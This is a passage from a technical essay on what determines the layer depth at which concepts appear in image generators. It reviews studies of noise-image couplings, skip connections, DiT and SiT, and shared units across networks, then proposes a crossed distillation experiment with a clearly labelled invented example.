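the average picture minus the noise. The network doesn't need to represent a tree or a face to give it. With a coupling that assigns one picture $G(z)$ to each noise sample, the best answer is $G(z) - z$, which contains the whole picture. The last hidden layers must therefore carry the picture's content at the very first step. At least at this step, changing the coupling has to change the hidden layers, whatever the architecture. The equations don't determine how early in the network the content has to appear.

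In *The Coupling Within*, Berthelot, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained TarFlow, a normalizing flow made of transformer blocks, on ImageNet and used it to find a noise vector for each picture. They then trained a second transformer, SiT-XL, by flow matching on these pairs of noise vectors and pictures. For comparison, they trained the same architecture with independent matching and with optimal transport over the entire training set. The results below are for pictures of 64 × 64 pixels.

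| Coupling | FID, 31 network calls | FID, 7 network calls | Curvature of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.57 | 13.01 | 0.0864 |
| Optimal transport | 2.68 | 6.41 | 0.0767 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.78 | 3.23 | 0.0435 |

The coupling clearly changed the learned function, since the paths from noise to picture became much straighter. Berthelot and colleagues did not probe the hidden layers of SiT-XL, so it is still unknown whether concepts appeared at different depths.

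It's also unclear which pairing the new model learned. If it had followed its training pairs exactly, it would have turned each noise vector into the same picture as TarFlow. In the examples Berthelot and colleagues show, the two models' pictures from the same noise often resembled each other but were clearly different. They suggest that the two architectures have different inductive biases or that the sampling procedure introduces errors. The training pairs evidently influence the pairing the model learns but don't fully determine it.

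These models receive a class label, which limits what the coupling can affect. TarFlow maps the pictures of every class to the same Gaussian. If it did so perfectly, the noise vector would contain no information about the class, however it was paired with pictures. A new coupling could change which noise vectors produce a sitting dog and which produce a running one, but the label would still determine that the picture shows a dog.

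Berthelot and colleagues also examined how TarFlow arranges pictures in its latent space. TarFlow adds a little noise to each picture before encoding it. They scaled distances so that the latents of unrelated pictures with unrelated noise lie 1 apart. At their usual setting for small pictures, the latents of different pictures with the same noise were closer together (0.57) than those of the same picture with different noise (0.85). On larger pictures, first compressed by an autoencoder, the latents of the same picture with different noise were closer together (0.69) than those of different pictures with the same noise (0.80) at one of the settings they tested.

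A concept might therefore be hard to find by looking at a latent's neighbours, but the distances don't show how well a linear probe would work. Each distance sums differences over thousands of coordinates, while a probe needs only one direction that consistently separates latents with the concept from those without it.

### The noising process and the order in time

Changing how training adds noise can change the order in which a diffusion model generates the features of a picture. A picture can be written as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine detail. In natural images, the low frequencies vary much more than the high ones. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that standard diffusion adds white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies and therefore obscures the fine detail first.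 The reverse process then restores the broad areas before the detail.

The same paper tests a noising process that corrupts all frequencies at the same rate, which removes the coarse-to-fine order. This process did markedly better than the usual one on datasets where high frequencies matter most, and about as well on standard image benchmarks. A diffusion model therefore doesn't need to follow that order to produce good images.

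In the two-pixel example, this order can change while the pairing stays the same. As white noise decreases, its variance falls below 1.6, the variance of the pixels' shared brightness, before it falls below 0.4, the variance of their difference, so the shared brightness emerges first. If the noise in each component is instead proportional to that component's variance, both emerge together.

In either case, the exact sampler makes its starting noise from standard Gaussian numbers, and the same numbers lead to the same two pixels. This exact match is a property of Gaussian data, but it shows that the noising process can change the timeline without changing the pairing.

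*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) examines a different kind of order in real images. The method adds noise to an image up to time $t$ and then runs the reverse process from there. With little noise, the resulting image keeps the original class and differs only in detail, but beyond a threshold, the probability of recovering the class drops suddenly. The paper derives this behaviour for artificial data with a hierarchy of features and confirms it with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels.

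The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) puts the threshold at about 60 to 70% of the way to pure noise. It uses 344 starting pictures with 128 repetitions each and compares the results using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The class is therefore determined fairly early in generation, and the detail later.

This order in time doesn't imply that the class appears in an early layer, since a network could detect it at block 12 at every step. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) cites a possible link between the order in time and the order across layers. On data with a tree of features, the ideal denoiser can use belief propagation, an algorithm that passes information from the details up to the class and back down. Mei (2024) shows that U-Nets can approximate this algorithm efficiently. The hierarchy in the data would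 then correspond to the levels of the network, but partly because the shape of a U-Net suits that hierarchy.

Chen and colleagues came closest to removing the time axis by training their final network at one fixed noise level instead of many. A network trained this way can't carry a sample from pure noise to a picture, so it has no pairing between noise latents and outputs. Yet the accuracy of a linear probe for class at the middle of the network fell only from 64.5% to 61.5%. For this concept and this layer, learning to remove noise from a code seems to matter more than a finished generator's pairing of latents with outputs.

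### Opposite depth profiles in transformers

Outside image generation, *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, September 2026) directly compared how distinct visual and textual concepts are across transformer layers, and found that the two can follow opposite trends. In several image encoders, concepts became more distinct towards the last layers. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, they generally became less distinct, especially when the concept was a group of related words.

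For each concept and layer, Tang and colleagues took 50 examples and fitted a "capsule", the region within a certain angle of the examples' average direction and within their range of lengths. They then checked which new examples fell inside. If $\rho^+$ is the share of new examples with the concept that do and $\rho^-$ the share of examples without it, the score is

$$\text{Dis} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^+ + \rho^-}.$$

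A score of 0.5 means that the capsule doesn't distinguish the concept. Averaged over layers, the word groups scored 0.786, but the visual concepts scored only 0.551 in the smaller of two CLIP image encoders and between 0.50 and 0.53 elsewhere. Since about 94% of the examples with a concept fell inside its capsule, a score of 0.551 implies that roughly 77% of the pictures without the concept were also inside it. The visual profiles therefore describe small changes just above chance. A linear probe could do much better, because it separates two groups with a boundary instead of enclosing one of them in a region.

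The opposite profiles fit the view that a transformer's architecture alone doesn't determine where concepts appear. But the comparison doesn't isolate the kind of concept, because the models also differ in their training data, objectives and sizes, and the concepts come from different collections. In addition, a word group is defined by the words that enter at the first layer, whereas an image encoder receives patches and has to identify the object they form.

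Qwen2.5-1.5B and the language-model part of Qwen2-VL-2B are the closest match in architecture, with 28 layers each. In the language-model part of Qwen2-VL-2B, Tang and colleagues measured an average of 0.507 for visual concepts, which is too close to chance to show a clear profile. None of the models generates images, so the concepts describe the network's input rather than an image it will produce.

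## Changing the architecture while keeping the latent space

If the argument is right, a depth profile should also stay the same when only the architecture changes. To test this, a researcher would train two networks with different architectures on the same pictures, using the same autoencoder and objective (and the same text encoder, if they take prompts), then compare their profiles layer by layer. Few published comparisons keep all of these fixed. Many use finished models from different developers, which differ in several ways.

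### Concepts that different generators share

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, looked for common patterns in five GANs: three versions of StyleGAN, a Progressive GAN and BigGAN. At any layer, a convolutional generator produces $C$ numbers, one per channel, at each of $S$ positions. For picture $i$, these form a table $Z_i$ with $C$ rows and $S$ columns. Oldfield and colleagues approximated the tables of many pictures by

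$$Z_i \approx A \Lambda_i P^\top.$$

Each column of $P$ marks a region of the picture and contains no negative numbers. Each column of $A$ is a combination of channels, called an appearance. The entries of $\Lambda_i$ measure how strongly picture $i$ shows each appearance in each region. All pictures from one generator share the same $A$ and $P$, and fitting them requires no labels.

In all five generators, one appearance corresponded to "background". Writing it into the activations at an object's position removed the object and filled the gap with suitable scenery. Oldfield and colleagues found this agreement surprising because the generators are so different. But all five are convolutional GANs, and nearly every photograph has a background, so they could easily have this concept in common. The training data also varied, across five datasets.

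*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) covers a wider range of architectures and compares single units. Its eight models include three GANs and five networks that encode existing pictures. Three of the encoders are convolutional and two are transformers. The researchers generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN, passed them to the encoders and recorded where each unit was active. After enlarging the activation maps to a common size, they computed the correlation between each GAN unit $u$ and each encoder unit $v$ over all pictures and positions:

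$$r(u, v) = \frac{\text{Cov}(u, v)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(u)\,\text{Var}(v)}}.$$

A pair of units counted only if each was among the other's five best matches. A GAN unit counted as common to several models only if it had such a partner in every encoder. Merging units that responded to the same thing typically left about 50 concepts per dataset. For pictures of a tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these included heads, hands, shirts and the fish itself, as well as contours and shading.

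Most of these models learned from ImageNet, but their objectives and architectures differed widely. The matches between them are therefore good evidence that some concepts depend mainly on the data. However, the rule for keeping a pair is relative, so it can keep a unit's best match in another network even when that match is poor.

In a follow-up, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked how the number of shared units changes with the size of the model. For vision, they matched one-step generators built on the DiT architecture with three families of image encoders, using 50,000 generated pictures. This time each unit had to be the other's single best match. The number of shared units followed

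$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the average number of units in the two models and $\alpha$ lay between about 0.5 and 0.7. A tenfold increase in units therefore yields only three to five times as many shared ones, so their share falls by half or more. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, which makes it unlikely that the matching procedure creates the pattern.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by competition for units. The features that reduce the training loss most each get their own unit, and separately trained networks learn the same ones. Less important features share units, in combinations that vary from network to network. Two large models could therefore represent the same minor concept without having matching units for it.

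### Sharing a concept without sharing its depth

Suppose one generator has a tree unit in layer 3 and another has one in layer 8, and both units respond to exactly the same parts of every picture. Their correlation is 1, so the matching procedure counts "tree" as a shared concept. *Rosetta Neurons* compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other, on the expectation that the layer expressing a concept will differ between models. The number of matches therefore doesn't show whether the models express concepts at the same depth.

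In a transformer, the depth at which object units peak can change without changing the mapping from latents to pictures. A transformer block computes $h + f(h)$, so a block with $f = 0 $ passes its input on unchanged. If a network has 28 blocks and its object units peak at block 14, inserting 28 of these blocks before its output moves the peak from 50% to 25% of its depth. The new network contains all the old units and produces the same picture from every latent, but the peaks don't match after adjusting for the number of layers. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a lopsided network, so the prediction can only apply to networks produced by training.

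### Layer roles in text-to-image models

Schaerf examined which layers in several diffusion models affect which aspects of a picture. The experiment generates an original picture and an edited one in parallel. At one layer, the edited picture's activations replace the original's at every denoising step, and the later layers use them. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers carry over the edited picture's structure, content, or surface details and colours.

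Almost all the models had layers for each of these aspects, but in different places. In most models, the content layers came before the surface layers, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the reverse order. The most important layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 were towards the end of the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), they were at the bottleneck and just after it, and in Kandinsky, they were all in the half that enlarges the grid. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which are transformers, also had different layers for different aspects.

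The differences are evidence against a fixed order of layers for all generators, but the models differed in more than architecture. They learned from different image collections and use different text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 work on a latent code with four numbers at each position, while the codes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux have 16. SDXL has a newly trained autoencoder, and its U-Net has three upsampling blocks where the earlier versions have four. Any of these changes could have moved the important layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which are the most similar pair, had their most important layers in the same part of the network, as we would expect whether the architecture or the latent space determines where those layers are.

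As in the interventions by Tinaz and colleagues, a U-Net's skip connections carry the original activations past the edited layer, so an edit can fail to transfer content even when the layer represents it clearly. Schaerf reports the results as example pictures, not scores, so it's hard to tell how sharply the roles are separated.

*ReaDiT Guidance* (Mahajan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that layers differ more from one another in a U-Net than in a transformer. To steer generation, the researchers wanted to read a picture's spatial layout from the activations. They took three feature maps from each of the three upsampling blocks of SDXL, a U-Net, and one from each of the last nine blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3), a transformer. When they displayed the three main directions of variation as colours, SDXL's maps ranged from coarse to fine, while SD3's looked nearly alike. A linear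 transformation from one SD3 block to the others accounted for 70% of the variation on average.

They then trained a separate network on each block's activations to predict the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. Using a single block consistently gave a lower error than combining the last ten, in both the medium and the large version of SD3. Ten blocks contain at least as much information as any one of them, so combining them must have made the prediction harder to learn. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that redundant inputs made the learned weights unstable.

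They attribute the contrast to architecture, because a U-Net forces its layers into a hierarchy and a transformer keeps the same grid and width throughout. This is plausible, but they give no comparable percentage for SDXL, and the two models also differ in training data, autoencoder, text encoder and objective. The sampled layers aren't equivalent either, since they span the whole half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid but only the late part of the transformer.

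Blocks can also differ greatly when a linear map explains 70% of the variation. If a concept accounts for 5% of the variation in one block and is missing from the next, a linear map can still explain up to 95%. Late transformer blocks may be similar overall but differ in how well a probe detects a particular concept.

### Depth profiles on a constant grid

In the GAN studies, the order of concepts might have come from the grid growing across layers. All blocks of a DiT work on a grid of the same size, so any differences between them in how they represent concepts must have another cause. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed SiT-XL, a 28-block transformer trained on ImageNet, for the class of the picture in *No Other Representation Component Is Needed*. Accuracy rose up to about layer 20 and then fell, which they attribute to the last layers working on fine detail. Accuracy also improved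 as input noise decreased.

Chen and colleagues had also found that object class was easiest to read from the middle blocks of a 24-block transformer. Layers can therefore specialise without a resolution pyramid. But both results concern only object classes, so they don't show that a transformer processes layout, objects and colour in the same order as StyleGAN.

CIPS, a GAN design from 2020, also avoids the pyramid by computing each pixel independently, using its coordinates and the latent. If shifting the latent at early layers of such a network still changed the layout, and shifting it at late layers still changed the colours, grid size could not be the reason for this difference between layers.

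For at least one property, the level of the grid does matter in U-Nets. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, trained linear probes to predict an activation vector's position in the grid. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy exceeded 90% in the blocks with coarse grids, around the bottleneck, and was lower elsewhere. The task is easier on a coarse grid because there are fewer positions to choose from, but the coarse blocks remained clearly better even when the probes on fine blocks only had to predict the approximate position. Loos and Linhardt studied only U-Nets, and accuracy might vary across blocks quite differently in a DiT, which receives the position of every patch as part of its input.

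### One architecture with two objectives

DiT and SiT provide a useful control because they share an architecture but have different training objectives. DiT learns to predict the noise in a picture, while SiT learns to predict the velocity used in flow matching. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, both models were trained on ImageNet, took class labels instead of text prompts, and used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Features in both generally improved with depth and then declined, though the pattern across layers differed slightly between the two.

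This difference affected a training method that Jiang and colleagues propose. The method trains an early layer of the network to match a later, more informative layer in a slowly updated copy of the network, which receives a less noisy input. The table lists the target layer they chose for each model size.

| Size | Number of blocks | Target layer in DiT | Target layer in SiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 7 | 8 |
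| L | 24 | 14 | 16 |
| XL | 28 | 16 | 20 |

The target layers lie at about 57% of the network's depth in DiT and about 70% in SiT, regardless of model size. If these positions reflect where the features are best, the best features stay at the same relative depth when the number and width of layers change, as the claim about architecture predicts. These positions are weaker evidence than full profiles, because Jiang and colleagues chose them to suit the training method and ran their detailed tests of layer choices on the smallest SiT.

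The difference between DiT and SiT is a problem for the claim that the pairing determines what the hidden layers represent. Their noise schedules differ only in how they scale the noisy picture and how quickly the noise fades, so an exact deterministic sampler would turn the same starting noise into the same picture under either schedule. Two models with the same architecture, autoencoder and ideal pairing can therefore have somewhat different depth profiles because of their objectives.

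Jiang and colleagues' method also changes the profile without changing the network used for generation. It made the class easier to read across the blocks of SiT-XL, although their model had trained for 800 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 1,400. In the smallest SiT, training layer 3 to match layer 8 lowered FID from 33.02 to 29.10, while training it to match the copy's layer 3 raised FID to 37.08. The choice of training target can therefore affect how early in the network useful features appear.

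### Adding long skip connections

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, come closest to the test that the argument needs. They trained a 28-block DiT-XL from scratch on ImageNet, with and without long skip connections. The autoencoder, objective and training settings were the same, and neither model used text prompts. Each connection carries the activations of a block in the first half to its mirror image in the second half, as in a U-Net but without any change of grid. If $h$ is the ordinary input to the later block and $h_{\text{skip}}$ the input from the earlier one, the network computes

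$$h \leftarrow \text{Linear}(\text{Norm}([h, h_{\text{skip}}])),$$

where the square brackets join the two vectors into one. The connections added 5.1% to the number of parameters.

To judge the features, Meng and colleagues took activations from the best layers of each network. One test was to match points between pictures, such as the ear of one cat with the ear of another. In the simplest version, the predicted match is the position with the most similar activations. In other versions, they trained a readout on the activations or retrained the whole network for the task. Higher scores in the table are better, except for FID.

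| Measure | No long skips | Long skips | Long skips, a quarter of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 20.87 | 14.39 | 21.67 |
| Matching points, nothing trained | 34.68 | 41.10 | 38.85 |
| Matching points, trained readout | 52.62 | 60.68 | 57.36 |
| Matching points, whole network retrained | 64.70 | 65.69 | 64.43 |
| Segmenting pictures of horses, trained readout | 30.35 | 36.32 | 35.24 |

With a quarter of the training, the model with long skips makes pictures of about the same quality as the one without them, but its features are better, so better generation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The advantage almost vanished when Meng and colleagues retrained the whole network, which suggests that a DiT without long skips can learn good features for this task but doesn't learn them when trained to generate.

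Results from finished models were less consistent. On the simplest matching test, three transformers with nearly identical FID scores reached 44.01 (DiT, without long skips), 53.53 (U-ViT, with long skips) and 41.91 (Skip-DiT, with long skips). Their training differed, and without the controlled experiment one could have picked a pair to support either conclusion.

The long skips also changed how the matching score varied with depth. The score had one peak in the network without them and two in the network with them. The best three layers, counting from zero, were 13 to 15 without long skips and 14 to 16 with them, so the best region hardly moved. But when Meng and colleagues changed only the wiring, shifting the connections' point of symmetry away from the middle of the network, the later peak moved too.

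### Why the skips might matter

Meng and colleagues explain the effect by what the last layers need. Rearranging the flow-matching mixture $x_t = (1-t)z + tx$ of noise $z$ and clean picture $x$ gives

$$z = \frac{x_t - tx}{1-t}, \qquad x - z = \frac{x - x_t}{1-t}.$$

A network can predict either the noise or the velocity by first estimating the clean picture and then combining that estimate with its noisy input. Long skip connections let the noisy input bypass the middle layers, which would otherwise have to carry it along while computing what the picture shows.

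Mutual information estimates were consistent with this account. The middle layers of the network with skips contained less information about the noise and more about the clean picture. However, Meng and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions before making these estimates, which cancels much of the noise.

They also tried to separate the noise from the fine picture detail that skips are known to carry. They replaced the skip activations with fine detail from the clean picture and the actual noise, then swapped one of the two for an unrelated sample. Early in training, all these networks had lower losses than the one with ordinary skips, but they generated worse pictures, and one failed completely. Because the added signals revealed part of the answer during training, the experiment provides little evidence about how ordinary skips divide their capacity between noise and detail.

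Changing what the network predicts also tests the explanation. A network that predicts the clean picture does not need the noise in its last layers, so skip connections should help it less than a network that predicts velocity, which does need the noise. When Meng and colleagues added skips, the matching score rose only from 14.49 to 14.87 for the network that predicts clean pictures, and only from 33.65 to 34.91 for the one that predicts velocity. Both tests used a gentler form of skip connection that initially has no effect. Meng and colleagues report that the original form tended to bring larger gains for both targets. The larger gains for clean-picture prediction fit the explanation less well.

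In the networks without skips, the peak also clearly moved when the target changed from noise to velocity or to the clean picture. The code for each target came from a different project, so the target may not be the only cause. The network for clean pictures was JiT, a transformer designed for raw pixels, so the latent space probably changed too.

Networks with long skips can have different profiles depending on whether the skips were there from the start of training. Meng and colleagues added long skips to PixArt-Sigma, an already trained text-to-image transformer, and continued its training. The features improved slightly, but the profile kept its old shape and did not develop a second peak. They suspect that the network had already learned to carry noise and picture content in the same activations.

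The final variants added a resolution pyramid to the transformer with skips. Two of them changed the grid by merging and splitting patches. In these two, the simplest matching score rose from 41.10 to 44.35 and 45.96, but the score for segmenting horses fell from 36.32 to 28.02 and 29.81. Meng and colleagues attribute the fall to the coarse grid in the middle layers. So a single change of architecture can make one property easier to read and another harder, which an average over concepts would hide.

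### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. In Schaerf's summary, it holds that large models' representations are similar because the models all learn the structure of reality. Schaerf objects that diffusion models may contain similar components but arrange them in fundamentally different ways.

The objection is fair if "similar representations" includes the order of the layers. It is weaker if the hypothesis, like Maiorca's thesis, concerns which examples a network represents as similar, because those similarities can match across networks at different depths. The matched units in *Rosetta Neurons*, which come from networks with very different layers, support this kind of convergence. The follow-up supports it only in part, since larger models have more shared units but these make up a smaller fraction of the total.

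Even a complete confirmation of the hypothesis in its weaker reading would leave open whether architecture affects where concepts appear.

### The strong form and the weak form

The skip-connection experiment is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, that architecture is irrelevant. The training data, noise prior, autoencoder and objective all stayed fixed, but the profile gained a second peak, which shifted when the skip connections were moved.

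Meng and colleagues did not check whether their networks turn the same noise into the same picture, and the networks' different FID scores show that the learned functions are not identical. A large change in the pairing is still unlikely, because other studies found close agreement between the pictures from U-Nets and transformers, which differ much more than these networks do. Skips let information jump from an early block to a late one, so a defender could also argue that they change what "depth" means. But depth would then depend on the wiring, and the strong form would have no content left.

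The evidence on how readable concepts are gives more support to the weaker claim, that architecture matters less than the latent space. Long skips raised the simplest matching score by about 6 points. Replacing the noise-predicting DiT with JiT lowered it by about 20 points, though this changed the prediction target as well as the latent space. Chen and colleagues found that class accuracy differed by up to 40 points depending on the input they gave a transformer. These scores measure different things, but they suggest that changing the latent space can have a larger effect than changing the architecture.

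There is no such comparison for the location of the peak, because none of these studies measured how far it moves when only the autoencoder or the pairing changes. The symmetrical skips moved the best layers by one block out of 28, and the target layers in DiT-XL and SiT-XL are four blocks apart. That four-block gap comes from neither the architecture nor the latent space, so a ranking of causes would also have to include the training objective.

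## An experiment that would separate the causes

Adding long skip connections to a network was informative because little else changed. Finished models usually differ in architecture, autoencoder and training data at once, so a difference between two models' depth profiles can't show how much each factor contributed.

Adding more models helps only if they include the combinations that distinguish the causes. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks that encode pictures. They used each network's activations just before the output to compute how similar its representations of 22,248 pictures were to one another, and summarised the similarities in 50 dimensions. They then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks.

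Mahner and colleagues looked for causes by comparing groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. Among 64 classifiers trained on the same pictures, architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in scores. The confidence interval ran from −2% to 29%, so the effect could be absent or considerable. The estimate can be negative because it corrects for chance. Among 23 networks with the same architecture, the kind of task they had learned accounted for 60%. In another group, of only nine models, the training objective accounted for an estimated 38%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers could hold the other factors only approximately constant, and none of the comparisons varied a noise latent or its pairing with pictures.

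### Crossing architectures with pairings

A crossed design would train every architecture on every pairing. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on depth profiles. The following design is a proposal that combines existing methods:

1. Run a deterministic diffusion model on many noise latents and store each latent $z_i$ together with its picture $x_i$.
2. Train convolutional, transformer and fully connected generators to turn each $z_i$ into $x_i$ in a single pass.
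3. Change the latents in the table so that they pair with the pictures differently, and train all the generators again.
4. Measure the depth profile of every generator with probes and interventions, and repeat each training run with several random seeds.

For a table of $N$ pairs, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(G_\theta(z_i), x_i\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two pictures. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs*, point out that a GAN has to find a correspondence between noise and pictures and learn to compute it, both at once. With a stored table, the correspondence exists before training starts, so the experimenter can choose the pairing instead of leaving it to the network.

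The experiment should use single-pass generators, so that denoising steps can't be confused with layers. The generators should have no long skip connections and a grid of constant size, since skip connections or changes in grid size could affect the profile.

A convolutional network may learn a table more easily if the diffusion model that produced it was a U-Net. Making a second table from the same noise with a transformer would test this. A normalizing flow could also supply the pairs, as it did for Berthelot and colleagues.

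### Existing work with stored pairs

Researchers already train generators on such tables to speed up diffusion models. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a fast "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a slow "teacher". *Knowledge Distillation in Iterative Generative Models for Improved Sampling Speed* (Luhman and Luhman, 2021) distilled diffusion models trained on four sets of photographs. *One-Step Diffusion Distillation via Deep Equilibrium Models* (Geng, Pokle and Kolter, 2024) used transformers as students. Kang and colleagues distilled two large text-to-image models.

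| Work | Teacher's pictures | Stored pairs | Student | Student's starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luhman and Luhman | CIFAR-10, CelebA, LSUN bedrooms and churches | 1.024 million for each dataset | U-Net | Copied from the teacher |
| Geng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 million | Transformers | New |
| Kang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3 million and 12 million | U-Net | Copied from the teacher |
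| Kang and colleagues | SDXL | 8 million | U-Net | Copied from the teacher |

Luhman and Luhman note that any network could serve as the student, but they copied the teacher's weights to speed up training. The proposed experiment can't use this shortcut, because the student would start with the teacher's hidden layers. Geng and colleagues trained students that didn't start with the teacher's weights. One, a plain vision transformer with 85.2 million parameters, reached an FID of 11.49. Another reached 10.72 with 19.2 million parameters by applying the same few layers repeatedly until the activations settled. The plain transformer suits the experiment better, because repeated layers make "depth" ambiguous.

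The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing. Geng and colleagues generated their million pairs in about four hours on four graphics processors, and the table took 29 gigabytes of storage. At the speed they report, 800,000 training updates of the plain transformer take about 46 hours on a machine of this kind. Three architectures, four versions of the table and five seeds make 60 runs, or about 115 days on one such machine if every run took that long. A smaller table might be enough. In a CIFAR-10 test by Kang and colleagues, increasing the number of pairs from 50,000 to 200,000 lowered FID from 8.51 to 3.85, but increasing it to a million lowered FID only to 3.16.

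The choice of $d$ involves a compromise between image quality and a fair comparison of architectures. When Kang and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion with a squared error on the autoencoder's codes, FID was 110.55. With their version of a perceptual loss, it was 22.95. But a perceptual loss relies on a network trained to classify objects, so it could push every generator towards similar object representations and make the architectures look more alike than they are. One could check this by repeating part of the experiment with a plain pixel loss on simple pictures.

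Students also reproduce the pairing imperfectly, even when trained on eight million pairs. Kang and colleagues gave their SDXL student and its teacher the same noise and prompts and measured the perceptual distance between their pictures, where 0 means identical. The student scored 0.284, compared with 0.345 for SDXL-Lightning, a student that other researchers had trained by a different method. The experiment should therefore compare only generators with similar errors on new latents. If a re-paired table is harder to learn, experimenters can stop training on the original table early, when the errors match.

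### Changing the latents in the table

To turn a generator $G(z)$ into $G(A(z))$, where $A$ preserves the prior, we replace each latent $z_i$ in the table with $A^{-1}(z_i)$ and keep its picture unchanged. Every version of the table therefore contains the same pictures.

**A rotation** multiplies every latent by the same orthogonal matrix. The first layer of a fully connected network can absorb this matrix, so with Gaussian starting weights and plain gradient descent, the average profile should stay the same. If it changed, something would be wrong with the procedure. But a convolutional network receives the latent as a grid with the same shape as the picture. A rotation that mixes distant positions destroys the grid's spatial order, and a layer of small filters can't restore it. The same rotation could therefore change the convolutional network's profile but not the fully connected network's.

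One could test whether such a difference arises only at the input by putting a trainable linear layer in front of every network. For CIFAR-10, where the latent has 3,072 numbers, this layer would need about 9.4 million weights.

**The radius-dependent twist** has to be adapted to 3,072 dimensions. A Gaussian vector of that size almost always has a length between 53 and 58, so an angle that varied gently with length would be nearly the same for all latents, and the twist would amount to an ordinary rotation. One can instead divide the coordinates into 1,536 pairs and apply the smooth twist from the tree example to each pair, with an adjustable maximum angle $c$ in place of 360°. Raising $c$ in steps from 0° to 360° would show whether the depth profile moves further as the re-pairing becomes more severe.

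**A random shuffle** of the stored pictures among the latents leaves no rule to learn, because similar latents no longer have similar pictures. A network can only memorise the pairs. For a new latent, every picture is equally plausible, so the average picture has the lowest expected squared error.

A network with 85.2 million weights would probably produce blurs if it had to memorise a million pictures, because the pictures occupy about 3 gigabytes uncompressed, at 3,072 bytes each, and the weights only 0.34, at four bytes each. A shuffled table should therefore contain only a few thousand pairs, and the control should be an unshuffled table of the same size. Probes would have to use the training latents, with one part for fitting and another for testing. The result would describe how networks memorise, which may have little to do with how they generate new pictures.

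**The effect of latent dimension** is easiest to test by adding numbers to the latent that don't affect the picture. For CIFAR-10, one extra random number at each of the 1,024 grid positions would raise the dimension from 3,072 to 4,096. If this changed the profile, the size of the latent space would matter in itself. Making the latent smaller is harder, because the picture depends on all 3,072 numbers, and a different teacher with a smaller latent would also produce different pictures.

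### What each explanation predicts

Two generators that compute the same pairing produce the same image from each latent. A given probe applied to the latents or the images must therefore be equally accurate for both, whatever their architectures. Its accuracy can differ only in the layers in between, so an analysis that includes the latents and images would underestimate the influence of architecture.

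| Cause of the profile | Different architectures, same pairing | Same architecture, different pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing alone | Profiles match | Profiles differ |
| Architecture alone | Profiles differ | Profiles match |
| Both, independently | Profiles differ by the same amount for every pairing | Profiles differ by the same amount for every architecture |
| A combination of the two | The difference depends on the pairing | The difference depends on the architecture |
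| Only factors that the design holds constant, such as the pictures or objective | Profiles match | Profiles match |

The strong form of the claim predicts the pattern expected if only the pairing matters, except that a rotation need not change anything. The weak form allows for differences between architectures but predicts larger differences between pairings.

A shift under the twist could occur simply because the network uses its first few layers to undo the twist, which would make every concept appear a few layers later. To check, one could compare the network's later layers with those of a generator trained on the original table. If they matched closely, the new pairing would have delayed the computation without reorganising it.

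Probe results also need a causal test. Experimenters can move a layer's activations a fixed distance along the probe's direction, measured relative to their usual spread, and count how often a dog appears in or disappears from the picture. Moving the activations equally far in random directions provides a baseline. If the probe results and intervention effects peak at different layers, experimenters should report a separate layer-by-layer profile for each.

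### An invented example

Suppose the concept "dog" peaks at the following relative depths, where 0 is the latent and 1 is the picture. All numbers in this example are made up.

| Network | Pairing A | Pairing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.725 | 0.575 |

An analysis of variance divides the total variation among the causes. The squared distances of the four peaks from the overall average add up to 0.0925. The averages for the two pairings lie 0.15 from the overall average, and those for the two architectures lie 0.025 from it. The contributions are therefore

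$$4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.09 \quad \text{(pairing)}, \qquad 4 \times 0.025^2 = 0.0025 \quad \text{(architecture)}.$$

Pairing accounts for about 97% of the variation and architecture for about 3%. No variation is left for an interaction between the two, because pairing B moves the peak by 0.30 in both networks.

These shares depend on which pairings the experimenter chooses. Suppose a milder pairing C puts the peaks at 0.42 and 0.47. If the experiment had used A and C, pairing would account for 14% of the variation and architecture for 86%, although the architectures would still differ by 0.05. A report should therefore give the shifts and the severity of each re-pairing, such as the value of $c$ for a twist.

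Now suppose that the results are different:

| Network | Pairing A | Pairing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Transformer | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 |

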